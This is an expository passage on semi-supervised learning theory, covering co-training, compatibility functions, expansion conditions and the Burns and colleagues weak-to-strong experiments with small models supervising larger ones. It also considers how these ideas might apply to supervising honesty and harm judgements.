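Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four universities. They set aside 263 pages for testing and gave the learner correct labels for only 12 of the rest, three course pages and nine others. They trained two simple classifiers based on word counts, one for each view. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier looked at a pool of 75 unlabeled pages and labelled the four it was most confident about, one as a course page and three as other pages. Both classifiers then trained on the enlarged set. The error rates, averaged over five random splits of the data, were as follows:

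| Classifier | 12 correct labels only | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Link text | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

A classifier that never answered "course" would have had an error rate of 22%.

The page-text classifier halved its error rate and became much more accurate than the link-text classifier that had supplied half of its new labels. This fits the theory, but the conditions were favourable. Each classifier labelled only the pages it was surest about, so those labels were probably more accurate than its labels would be on average. The link-text classifier hardly improved, which Blum and Mitchell suggest may be because links contain so few words. They tested one data set and one category, and did not measure how close the views were to being independent. Some dependence is likely, since a page for a chemistry course will tend to attract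 links that mention chemistry.

### When one view lacks information

A link that only reads "click here" reveals nothing about the page behind it, so the assumption that each view is enough by itself is rarely exact. Sridharan and Kakade (2008), in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-view Learning*, worked out what the shortfall costs. As Mey and Loog present the result, the learner chooses a pair of rules, one for each view, that fits the labels and rarely disagrees with itself on unlabeled data. With enough labels, the average error of the two rules is at most

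$$\beta_* + \epsilon_{\text{bayes}} + \epsilon + \sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{info}}}$$

Here β<sub>*</sub> is the lowest error possible with both views, ε<sub>bayes</sub> allows for the limits of the hypothesis classes, and ε is the usual error from having a finite number of labels. The last term is the penalty, and ε<sub>info</sub> is the most information about the label that either view could add once the other is known.

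Because of the square root, even a small amount of missing information can add a lot of error. If ε<sub>info</sub> is 0.01, the penalty is 0.1, or ten percentage points of error. Cutting the penalty to one point requires reducing the missing information by a factor of 100.

Unlabeled data may not help even when the penalty is small. Suppose the two views are identical copies of the page. Neither copy adds anything to the other, so the penalty is zero. But any rule gives the same answer on both copies, so checking for agreement eliminates no rules. Two views are useful only if wrong rules give different answers on them.

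### From agreement to compatibility

Balcan and Blum (2009), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, treat agreement between views as one case of a more general idea. They define a compatibility function χ(*h*, *x*), which gives a score between 0 and 1 for how well a rule *h* suits an unlabeled input *x*. In co-training, the score is 1 if the rule's two halves agree on *x* and 0 if they do not. For a version of the cluster assumption, it can be 1 if *x* is at least a certain distance from the rule's boundary. The unsupervised loss of a rule is the average amount by which it falls short:

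$$R_{\text{unl}}(h) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X}\,[\chi(h, X)]$$

Because this is an average over single inputs, the learner can estimate it from unlabeled data.

The simplest of Balcan and Blum's theorems assumes that the hypothesis class *H* is finite and contains the true rule, and that the true rule has an unsupervised loss of zero. Let *H*(ε) be the set of rules whose unsupervised loss is at most ε. To reach an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

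$$n = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[\ln |H(\epsilon)| + \ln \frac{2}{\delta}\right]$$

correct labels. The number of unlabeled inputs follows from the same formula with the whole class *H* in place of *H*(ε). A rule with an unsupervised loss above ε survives *m* unlabeled inputs with a probability of at most (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, so enough of them eliminate all such rules. The labels then eliminate the inaccurate rules among the survivors in the same way.

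Suppose there are a million rules, only eight of which are compatible, and both ε and δ are 0.05. The learner then needs 351 unlabeled inputs and 116 labels. The standard bound without unlabeled data is 337 labels. The class shrinks by a factor of 125,000, but the number of labels falls by only about two thirds because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules.

When the class contains infinitely many rules, Balcan and Blum count the ways its compatible rules can label a sample. If the inputs form two well-separated groups, infinitely many straight lines run through the gap, but they all split the data in the same place. The compatible rules can therefore label the sample in only four ways: either group is spam, both are, or neither is.

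Conditional independence can also let a learner detect a flawed rule without any labels. Suppose the two views are of the same kind, so that one rule applies to both, and that this rule is wrong on 30% of each class. Its two answers about a page differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. Balcan and Blum prove that a rule can avoid such disagreements only if it is close to the true rule, close to its opposite, or gives nearly all inputs the same label. With enough unlabeled data, the learner then needs only one correct label. Balcan and Blum add that a weaker condition, expansion, can replace independence.

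If that one label comes from a supervisor with a 30% error rate, the learner has a 30% chance of choosing the opposite rule and getting nearly everything wrong. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over 100 such labels makes this very unlikely, as it did for a single cluster.

Such a strong conclusion also casts doubt on the assumption of independence. Blum and Mitchell first call it somewhat plausible, because different people write the page and the link, but then note that their theorem makes it seem less plausible. People can sort web pages by topic, language or purpose. If the two views were exactly independent given one of these distinctions, no other distinction would produce consistent agreement between the views.

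### When the true rule is incompatible

If the true rule has an unsupervised loss of *t*, the learner must keep every rule with a loss of up to about *t* + 2ε, and it needs more labels to choose among them. If it sets a limit below *t*, it may discard the true rule, and no number of labels will recover it. More generally, Ben-David and colleagues state that if the true rule is in the hypothesis class but differs from every compatible rule on more than a share ε of the inputs, the learner's error will be above ε however many labels it has. In their example of two bell curves that merge into a single hump, a learner that only accepts boundaries through sparse regions discards the best boundary at the outset.

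A common compromise is to minimise the error on the labels plus a weight λ times the unsupervised loss. Balcan and Blum give an example in which no weight works. One rule is fully compatible, with an unsupervised loss of 0, but is wrong half the time. Another has a loss of 0.5 and is wrong 10% of the time. All the others have a loss of 0.6, and there are so many that some fit the labels perfectly by luck, although they are wrong nearly half the time. The learner should choose the second rule, but it will prefer that rule to the first only if λ is below 0.8, and to the lucky ones only if λ is above 1. Balcan and Blum instead base the penalty on how many different labellings the rules at each level of compatibility allow, so the penalty jumps at a loss of 0.6, where the many other rules are included.

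They also show how to limit the damage from a bad compatibility function. The learner can rank the rules by compatibility, rank them again without using the unlabeled data, and take rules alternately from the two lists. This requires at most about 1/ε more labels than using the better list alone, or about 20 more for an error of 5%.

That safeguard relies on correct labels. When the labels come from a weak supervisor, the supervisor's own rule fits them perfectly, so a learner using the list that ignores unlabeled data can end up copying the supervisor. Compatibility can correct the supervisor only if it excludes the supervisor's rule and keeps the true one. In the seminar example, it does not exclude the supervisor's rule. The mistaken rules on link text and page text agree about every page, so they are fully compatible, and they fit the weak labels better than the true pair does.

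### How far unlabeled data can go without assumptions

Researchers have separately studied what unlabeled data can do for a learner that assumes no link between labels and inputs beyond its choice of hypothesis class. They again assume that the labels are correct.

Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that, in the worst case, a supervised learner needs at most a constant factor more labels than one that knows the distribution of inputs exactly, where the constant depends on the hypothesis class but not on the distribution. They proved versions of this for smooth distributions on a line. Suppose each email has a score, and all emails above some unknown cutoff are spam. The cutoff must lie between the highest-scoring email labeled legitimate and the lowest-scoring one labeled spam. A supervised learner can place its cutoff at one end of this gap, while one that knows the distribution can use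 Kääriäinen's method and pick the central cutoff. For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, their bounds give 300 labels without knowledge of the distribution and 185 with it. As the required confidence rises, the ratio approaches 2. These results are the same for every smooth distribution, because stretching or squeezing the scale can turn any one into any other, and the rule for spam is still a single cutoff.

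Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, showed that the conjecture largely holds for some classes and fails for others. Which happens depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For cutoffs it is 1, since no cutoff can make the lower of two scores spam and the higher one legitimate. If the VC dimension is finite, a supervised learner allowed twice the error needs more labels than a learner with unlabeled data by a factor of at most the VC dimension times log(1/ε), up to a constant. This is close to the conjecture, apart from the doubled error and the logarithm. If the VC dimension is infinite, the gap can be infinite too. For one such class, they describe a family of distributions on which a learner with unlabeled data succeeds with a limited number of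 labels, while no fixed number is enough for a supervised learner to do reliably better than guessing.

Their construction works like a long questionnaire. Each input is one person's yes-or-no answers, and the label is the answer to one particular question, but the learner does not know which. Most questions are almost always answered "no". The learner can identify these from unlabeled questionnaires and replace them all with a single rule that always answers "no". Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, measured the gap between learners that know the distribution and learners that don't. They used questionnaires with *n* questions, one of which divides people evenly while each of the others gets a small share of yeses. Suppose that share is 1%, there are a million questions, and the label is the answer to the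 one that divides people. If the learner has labels for four people, two of them "yes", about 98 wrong questions will match all four labels by chance. A learner that knows the distribution already knows which question divides people.

Golovnev and colleagues prove that the advantage grows in proportion to log *n*, as does the VC dimension of this class, so the advantage has no upper limit but grows slowly. With eight people labelled, four of them "yes", the expected number of chance matches falls from 98 to about 0.01.

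They also prove that the advantage disappears when the hypothesis class contains every possible labelling. Mey and Loog state this result for a finite set of inputs. Any supervised learner that fits its labels perfectly does as well as one that also uses unlabeled data, with the same number of labels, if it is allowed twice the error and twice the chance of failure. This is because knowing which inputs are common does not help a learner predict the labels it has not seen. By the same reasoning, a network that could fit any labels would gain nothing from unlabeled data unless its architecture or training favoured some rules over others.

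The questionnaire is an artificial case. In *Effective Semisupervised Learning on Manifolds*, Globerson, Livni and Shalev-Shwartz (2017) looked for a similar gap in a more commonly used approach. As Mey and Loog describe the setting, each rule labels points 1 if they satisfy certain polynomial equations, such as those of a circle or a parabola, and 0 otherwise. This class of rules has infinite VC dimension. But suppose all the inputs lie on three such curves. Any other curve of this kind meets them at only a few points, so a learner given those three has only eight labellings to consider. Globerson and colleagues prove that the gap between this learner and a supervised one can be arbitrarily large. Göpfert and colleagues' objection to Niyogi's circle applies here too, because this learner is also given the exact distribution.

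### Two views of an honest or harmless answer

None of these papers applies co-training to honesty or harm, so any pair of views proposed for either is an inference. Each view would have to nearly determine the label on its own, and a supervisor's mistakes on one view would have to look random from the other.

For honesty, one candidate pair of views is an assistant's answer under pressure and its answer to the same question in neutral terms. The MASK benchmark compares these two answers. Neither is enough alone, because an assistant that calls a poisonous mushroom safe may believe it, and only comparing the two answers would show whether it does. Each view therefore lacks much information about the label, so Sridharan and Kakade's penalty would be large.

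Another candidate pair is the text of an answer and the model's activations. These are hard to treat as independent, because the model computes the text from the activations. If confident wording misleads a human rater, the activations probably reflect that wording too, and a learner that uses them could reproduce the rater's mistakes, as in the seminar example. Two answers to differently worded versions of the same question seem no better, since both come from the same model and probably share its errors.

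Blum and Mitchell found independence plausible because the page and the link have different authors. That suggests looking for views with different origins. For a program written by an assistant, these might be the source code and a record of what the program did when run. A misleading comment in the code could cause a reviewer to overlook a harmful function, but the comment would not affect the record. However, if the function runs only on a date that the tests did not cover, the record would not show it either.

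For a request, the two views might be its wording and the sender's other messages. A question about poisons could come from a novelist or a poisoner, and the other messages might show which. These views are better suited to judging the sender's intent than to judging harm, because the same instructions could be dangerous whoever asked for them.

Someone trying to deceive might also hide the same thing from both views, which would make the errors coincide. To check for this, a researcher would need some programs known to be harmful, and would need to test whether the reviewer misses some kinds of record more often than others. Agreement between the views would not be enough, since the two mistaken rules in the seminar example agreed on every page.

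## Movie reviews labelled by two words: the expansion condition

In co-training, the learner cannot copy its supervisor's mistakes because those mistakes depend on information the learner never receives. More often, the learner sees everything the supervisor does. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a condition under which such a learner can still correct its supervisor. The condition is a version of expansion, which can also replace independence in co-training. Roughly, the inputs the supervisor gets wrong must have many neighbours it gets right. In the paper's example, the supervisor labels film reviews based on two words.

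### A rule that one learner copies and another cannot

The reviews come from the film website IMDb, and half of them are positive. The supervisor labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs in it more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. Otherwise it abstains, so it labels only 6% of the reviews. Among those, it correctly labels 89.5% of the negative reviews and 67.1% of the positive ones. Its mistakes are systematic. For example, it always labels a review positive if the review calls watching the film "an incredible burden" and otherwise uses neither word.

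A bag-of-words learner ignores word order and adds up a score for each word in a review. It can match every weak label by giving "incredible" a high score, "horrible" a low one and every other word zero. In Lang and colleagues' experiment, this learner had exactly the supervisor's accuracy on the labelled reviews. It classified all other reviews as negative, so its overall accuracy was 50.1%. A penalty on large scores during training might have made it use other words too.

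The other learner is a linear classifier trained on vectors from SentenceBERT, a language model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The classifier cannot reproduce the two-word rule exactly from these vectors. It averaged 81.8% accuracy over five runs, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels. Both learners had the same supervisor, so the difference between them came from how they represented the reviews.

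### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

To explain the difference, Lang and colleagues first define a neighbourhood, the set of inputs that count as close to a given input *x*. If *x* is a neighbour of *x′*, then *x′* is also a neighbour of *x*. In the experiment, the neighbours of a review are its paraphrases. For example, "an incredible burden" can become "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". The review is negative throughout, but the supervisor's label changes from "positive" to none and then to "negative".

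A learner is robust at an input if it gives that input and all its neighbours the same label. The bag-of-words copy of the rule is not robust, because its label flips when a paraphrase swaps one word for the other.

Expansion describes how the neighbourhoods connect two groups of inputs, *A* and *B*. Let *U* be a set of inputs in *B*, and let *N*(*U*) be all their neighbours. The distribution satisfies (*c*, *q*)-expansion on (*A*, *B*) if

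$$P(N(U)\mid A) > c\,P(U\mid B) \quad\text{whenever}\quad P(U\mid B) > q$$

Lang and colleagues study label correction within one class at a time, such as negative reviews. *B* contains the reviews in that class that the supervisor labels correctly, and *A* those it labels wrongly. If *c* is 0.8 and *U* makes up 90% of *B*, the neighbours of *U* must make up more than 72% of *A*.

It is enough for the condition to hold for the sets *U* on which some learner in the hypothesis class is both right and robust, so the choice of learner matters as well as the distribution of reviews.

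### How expansion forces corrections

A robust learner that classifies the "horrible burden" review as negative must also classify the "incredible burden" review as negative, even though its weak label is positive. If there are many such pairs, a robust learner that is right about most of the correctly labelled reviews must also correct many of the wrong labels.

The figures for negative reviews show how much this limits the learner's errors. Take 1,000 negative reviews, 110 of which the supervisor has mislabelled. The expansion is 0.848, and the learner disagrees with 120 of the weak labels. Suppose the learner is robust everywhere and wrong about 30 of the 890 correctly labelled reviews. It is then right about 97% of them, so expansion implies that it is right about at least 0.848 times that share, or 82%, of the 110 mislabelled reviews, which is 90 reviews. The 30 mistakes and 90 corrections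 account for all 120 disagreements. With 40 mistakes there would be at least 129 disagreements, which is too many. In the worst case, the learner makes 30 new mistakes and leaves 20 wrong labels uncorrected, for an error rate of 5%.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem on correction is a simpler and looser version of this argument. Within one class, let α be the supervisor's error rate, err(*f*, *y*) the learner's true error rate and err(*f*, *ỹ*) its rate of disagreement with the weak labels. Then

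$$\text{err}(f,y) \le \text{err}(f,\tilde y) + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,P(f \text{ not robust})$$

Even without expansion, the learner's error is at most err(*f*, *ỹ*) + α, because it can be wrong only where it disagrees with the supervisor or where the supervisor is wrong. Expansion lowers this limit by 1.5*c*α. The last term is a penalty for inputs where the learner is not robust. If there are none, the theorem guarantees that the learner has a lower error than the supervisor when its disagreement with the weak labels is below 1.5*c*α.

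| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Expansion, *c* | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Learner's disagreement with weak labels | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Limit from the main theorem | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Limit from the tighter version | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Learner's true error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, both limits are below the supervisor's error, and the learner improved on its supervisor. For positive reviews, both are above it, so the theory does not guarantee improvement, and the learner did slightly worse than its supervisor. Lang and colleagues describe the learner's errors as the worst of five runs. That cannot be quite right for the negative reviews, where they also report an average accuracy of 95.5%, but by either figure the learner made less than half as many errors as its supervisor. On positive reviews, the learner's average accuracy was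 69.1%, two points above the supervisor's, but the standard deviation was 4.6 points, so the five runs do not show a clear difference.

These limits leave out the penalty for non-robust reviews, which Lang and colleagues ignored but which could be substantial. If the learner were not robust on 10% of reviews, the main theorem's limit would rise by about 3 points for negative reviews, to just above the supervisor's error, and by 19 points for positive ones. The theorem also applies only if disagreements and non-robust reviews together make up no more than a certain share of the class. For positive reviews that share is about 29%, and the disagreements alone reach it.

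### Reviews the supervisor never labelled

The supervisor abstains on 94% of the reviews, so most of the learner's accuracy depends on reviews without a weak label. Lang and colleagues' second theorem limits the learner's error on those reviews. If a robust learner misjudges unlabelled reviews that have enough neighbours among the correctly labelled ones, it must misjudge those neighbours too, which raises its disagreement with the weak labels.

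The theorem also assumes that the unlabelled reviews the learner gets right have enough neighbours among the mislabelled ones. If both kinds of expansion have the same factor *c*, and the learner fits the weak labels well enough, its error on unlabelled reviews in the class is at most

$$\max\left(q,\ \frac{\text{err}(f,\tilde y)-c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}\right) + \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right)P(f \text{ not robust})$$

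The learner disagrees with the weak labels it corrects, so the numerator subtracts *c*α from its disagreements. The floor of *q* is needed because sets smaller than *q* need not expand, and the learner could be wrong on such a set without any sign of it in the labelled data.

In the experiment, the expansion factors for negative reviews were 0.16 towards correctly labelled reviews and 0.98 towards mislabelled ones. For positive reviews they were 0.75 and 0.55. A version of the theorem that allows for two factors gave limits of 0.37 and 0.33 on the learner's error, again leaving out the penalty for non-robust reviews. The learner's errors in its worst runs were 0.16 and 0.29, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

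Blum and Mitchell's co-training is a special case. If two web pages count as neighbours whenever they have the same page text, a learner that uses only page text is robust everywhere, and conditional independence makes *c* equal to 1. The limit becomes (err(*f*, *ỹ*) − α)/(1 − 2α), which is the formula from the course-page example solved for the learner's error.

### What the earlier theorem on self-training required

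Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, had already used expansion to explain why a network can become more accurate than the model that labelled its training data. In their setting, two images are neighbours if some permitted alteration of one, such as a crop or a tiny change in its pixels, matches a permitted alteration of the other. The supervisor must mislabel less than a third of each class. Any set of images in a class that is no larger than the share the supervisor mislabels must have a neighbourhood more than three times its own size. Training rewards the learner for matching the weak labels and penalises it for changing its answer when an image is altered. The learner with the best score then satisfies

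$$\text{Err}(\text{learner}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(\text{supervisor}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

Here *c* is the expansion factor, and μ is an upper bound on the share of images whose true class can change under a permitted alteration. If *c* = 6 and the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, the learner's error is at most 4% plus 2.4μ. If *c* = 3, the first term rises to 10%, which equals the supervisor's error, so the learner is not guaranteed to do better than the supervisor.

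This theorem does not cover the two-word rule because it does not allow the supervisor to abstain. Counting each abstention as a mistake would require the rule to label at least two thirds of the reviews. The theorem also requires expansion in the other direction, from mislabelled inputs to correctly labelled ones. Lang and colleagues restated this requirement for the labelled reviews alone. The expansion factor then had to be above 0.49 for positive reviews, where they measured 0.32, and above 0.12 for negative reviews, where they measured 0.17.

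More generally, Wei and colleagues' guarantee is useful only if the learner gives the same answer to every permitted alteration of nearly every input. A review may have thousands of paraphrases, and the learner counts as non-robust at that review if a single odd one changes its answer. Lang and colleagues extend both their own theorems and the earlier one to learners that give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours. If a learner gives different labels to the two inputs in 1% of random pairs of neighbours, then at most 10% of inputs can be labelled differently from more than 10% of their neighbours, and only those inputs count as non-robust.

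Allowing the learner some inconsistency requires better-connected neighbourhoods. A set of reviews might have a large neighbourhood only because of a few improbable paraphrases, and the learner could get exactly those wrong. Lang and colleagues therefore require the neighbourhood to stay large even when connections that make up a small share of the total probability are removed. They call this robust expansion.

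### Estimating expansion from finite data

Expansion is a property of the whole distribution of inputs and usually does not show up in a sample. For example, two reviews in a collection of 25,000 are almost never paraphrases of each other. Wei and colleagues illustrate the same problem with images that a classifier had got wrong. They searched everything an image generator could produce for nearby images that the classifier got right, and the ones they found were much closer than the nearest images in a sample of 100,000.

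This is also why expansion can help where a search for clusters, such as Singh and colleagues' method, would need far too many unlabeled points. A neural network's rule applies to inputs between its training examples, so the network can be consistent across neighbours that nobody has collected. Wei and colleagues show that the amount of unlabeled data it needs can grow only polynomially with the number of dimensions, if a network can separate the classes with a large enough margin.

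To measure expansion, Lang and colleagues generated the missing neighbours. They had a language model paraphrase each mislabelled review without using either of the two words. GPT-4 then reworded a random sentence to include the word that leads the supervisor to the correct label, producing a correctly labelled neighbour. For any set *U* of correctly labelled reviews, they could then estimate expansion by dividing the share of generated neighbours that fall in *U* by the share of ordinary correctly labelled reviews that do.

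The expansion factor *c* is the smallest such ratio over all the relevant sets. If these were all possible subsets, an exact check would be coNP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. A hundred reviews already have about 10<sup>30</sup> subsets, and a single one that fails to expand is enough to break the condition. Because the theorems need only the sets that some learner in the hypothesis class can produce, a finite sample is enough to estimate the factor reliably. With high probability, the estimate exceeds the true value by no more than roughly

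$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{VC}}{n}}$$

up to constants and logarithms, where *n* is the number of reviews with generated neighbours and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the collection of sets. Finding the smallest ratio in the sample is still intractable, however.

As a shortcut, Lang and colleagues trained the classifier five times on random subsets of the labelled reviews, measured the ratio for each of the five resulting sets and kept the smallest. With only five tries, they may have missed the set with the lowest ratio, which would make their estimate too high. But their paraphrases cover only some of each review's neighbours, which makes the estimate too low. The figures of 0.848 and 0.497 are therefore evidence that expansion exists in this example, but not guaranteed values of *c*.

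### Overlap density and other measurements on language models

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) looked for the kind of input that lets a learner use its supervisor's correct labels to overcome the wrong ones. They suppose that inputs can contain easy patterns, which both the supervisor and the learner can use, and hard patterns, which only the learner can use. The supervisor reliably labels inputs that contain an easy pattern. Some of these inputs also contain a hard pattern, and the learner can use them to find out what the hard pattern means. It can then classify inputs that contain only the hard pattern, which the supervisor labels unreliably. Overlap density is the share of inputs that contain both kinds of pattern.

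In film reviews, the word "horrible" might be the easy pattern and sarcasm the hard one. A sarcastic review that also contains "horrible" gets the right label, so the learner learns something about sarcasm from it.

Shin and colleagues adapt Lang and colleagues' theorem by requiring expansion from correctly labelled overlap inputs to mislabelled inputs that have only a hard pattern. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 40 of 100 hard inputs, *c* is 0.8, and a robust learner agrees with the supervisor on 95% of the correctly labelled overlap inputs. The learner must then correctly label at least 76% of the 40, or about 30.

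Nobody marks which inputs contain which patterns, so Shin and colleagues estimated this in two steps. They counted an input as hard if the supervisor had low confidence on it. Among the rest, they counted as overlap the inputs whose activations were most similar to those for a hard input. They tried this on 19 language datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising an 8-billion-parameter one, and varied the share of overlap inputs in the training data from 0% to 100%. The learner's accuracy generally rose with that share. It could end up below its supervisor's when they found few overlap inputs or detected them poorly. In the best cases, it came close to the accuracy of a learner trained on true labels.

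This supports the idea but doesn't measure expansion directly. A larger share of overlap inputs also means fewer low-confidence ones, which probably have the most wrong labels, so cleaner labels may account for part of the gain. Shin and colleagues separate these two explanations better in an experiment with artificial data, where they kept 100 easy and 100 hard inputs and added overlap inputs five at a time. Most of the improvement over the supervisor came on the hard inputs, as the theory predicts.

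*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) studied the language model Llama 3 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, with weak labels from a model that had seen a few examples in its prompt. It estimated the learner's robustness, meaning how strongly small changes in an input affect its output. It also tracked how many wrong labels the learner corrected during training, which is the result that expansion is supposed to explain. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies neighbourhoods to models that score individual steps of biological reasoning. Its theorem limits the error that a learner trained to be robust makes on new data, but varied versions of a step keep that step's weak label. If the label is wrong, robustness alone will spread the mistake to the step's neighbours.

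### Testing the condition on a value

None of these experiments measured expansion for honesty or harm. The theory suggests testing whether small changes that preserve an input's meaning also preserve its value label, and whether the inputs the supervisor mislabels have many neighbours that it labels correctly.

The two-word rule does well on both counts because its mistakes depend on a review's wording. A paraphrase keeps the review's meaning, and therefore its true sentiment, but can change the rule's label. If a supervisor gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, none of the cases it gets wrong has a neighbour it gets right, and *c* is zero.

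Suppose a rater judges whether an assistant's statements about mushrooms are true. If a confident tone misleads the rater, they may still label a plainer version of the same false claim correctly, and a robust learner could use that label to correct the original mistake. But if the rater believes a poisonous species is edible, rewording the claim will not help. Likewise, if a reviewer does not understand a flaw in a program, they will pass every version that behaves the same way.

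Part of this can be tested without true labels, by having the supervisor label several paraphrases of each input. A supervisor that never changes its label provides no expansion when paraphrases are the neighbours. If it changes its label on a paraphrase that kept the true label, one of its two labels must be wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

The changes that keep the true label differ from value to value. Rewording a claim without changing its meaning leaves its truth unchanged. Honesty also depends on what the speaker believes. If an assistant thinks a mushroom is only probably safe, "it is certainly safe" overstates its belief and "it is probably safe" does not. The two statements therefore cannot count as neighbours for honesty, even though the more cautious wording may help a rater who trusts a confident tone. For preferences, rewriting an answer may change which answer people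 actually prefer. Whether small edits preserve harm labels is a separate empirical question.

If permitted edits could change the true label of just 5% of inputs, the limit on the learner's error in Wei and colleagues' bound with *c* = 6 would rise by 12 percentage points, which is more than the entire error of a supervisor that is wrong 10% of the time.

Someone therefore has to check which paraphrases keep the label. Lang and colleagues did this with a classifier trained on true labels, which rejected paraphrases that seemed to change the sentiment. To do the same for a value, researchers would need trusted labels for at least a sample of inputs and their paraphrases. The weak supervisor could not do this check, because it would reject every paraphrase on which its own answer changed, and only those paraphrases could correct it.

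## Small language models supervising larger ones

Researchers can test whether a large language model becomes more accurate than the small one that labelled its training examples, even without measuring expansion. Burns and colleagues established this experimental design in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family. When such an experiment concerns a value, the "true" labels are human judgements, so it tests whether the large model can recover those judgements from the small model's version of them.

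### The experiments at OpenAI

Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half. They trained a small model on the true labels of the first half, had it label the second half, and then trained a larger model on those weak labels. All the models were base models, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as assistants. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

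The researchers turned 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best next move. The third task was reward modelling, where the model had to predict which of two responses a human rater had preferred. OpenAI had collected these comparisons to train ChatGPT.

| Task | Performance gap recovered (PGR) | Effect of a larger learner |
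|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest learners | PGR rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | PGR fell |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stayed low |

Four of the language datasets come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements. The task in one is to judge whether someone's excuse is valid. For confidentiality, Burns and colleagues numbered the datasets in their plots instead of naming them, so readers cannot tell from the results whether moral judgements were easier or harder to recover than scientific facts.

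The learners copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between learner and supervisor was large, the learner's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the weak labels more closely. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires true labels. Larger learners copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them.

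Burns and colleagues also tried to train the learner to have something close to the robustness that the expansion theorems require. They had it reword each input and penalised it for changing its answer. This did not improve results on the datasets they tried, which is consistent with the theorems, since the supervisor may have made the same mistakes on the reworded versions.

### The poor result for human preferences

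Learners gained least on reward modelling, the task closest to human values. Burns and colleagues leave open why this happened, but two of their follow-up experiments narrow the possible explanations.

In one experiment, the learner first trained to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without seeing which response the rater had chosen. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. Stopping training at the best moment as well brought the PGR to between 30% and 40%. Part of the difficulty therefore lay in how the learner represented the conversations, and unlabeled text could improve that. However, some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the learner examples of good answers.

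The other experiment used a chain of models of increasing size, each of which trained on the previous model's labels and then labelled new examples for the next. This bootstrapping improved results in chess, where small gaps between supervisor and student had worked better than large ones, but not in reward modelling, where the PGR was low even for small gaps.

One possible explanation is that raters choose answers for different reasons, which the labels do not record. Two similar pairs of responses can then have opposite labels without either label being a mistake, so the learner has less structure it can use to correct wrong labels.

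Even a high PGR on this task would need careful interpretation, because the learner is scored against raters' choices, which can be wrong. Suppose raters choose the more accurate of two answers in 90 pairs out of 100, and a confident tone misleads them in the other 10. A learner that predicts the raters perfectly scores 100% but chooses the less accurate answer in those 10 pairs, while one that always picks the more accurate answer scores only 90%.

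### Rewarding the learner for trusting itself

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the learner for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the weak labels. For a yes-or-no question *x*, the combined loss is

$$L(f) = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predicting a probability that differs from a target. The learner's probability of "yes" is *f*(*x*), the supervisor's is *f<sub>w</sub>*(*x*), and the last term is the learner's answer rounded to 1 or 0. The target mixes the two models' answers, and α sets the learner's share.

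Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the learner's own answer rounds to "no", and α, the weight on the learner's answer, is 0.75. The target probability of "yes" is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training pushes the learner towards "no". For the largest learners, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so they first learned the task from the supervisor's labels and later trained mostly on their own answers.

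The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest learner. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller learners. This pattern fits the method's main assumption, that the learner is usually right when it confidently disagrees with its supervisor. The method is closely related to entropy minimisation, a semi-supervised technique that favours rules with few inputs near the boundary. It can therefore mislead the learner when the correct boundary runs through a dense region, as with the two overlapping bell curves.

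The method also requires an estimate of how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets and set the rounding threshold so that half the examples in each batch counted as "yes". They got poor results with confidence losses when one answer was much more common than the other, or when they didn't set the threshold this way. Harmful requests may be a small fraction of all requests, and a supervisor that overlooks some kinds of harm would underestimate that fraction.

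### How people differ from small supervisors

Burns and colleagues identify two important differences between their experiments and people supervising a more capable model. Both could make their results too optimistic.

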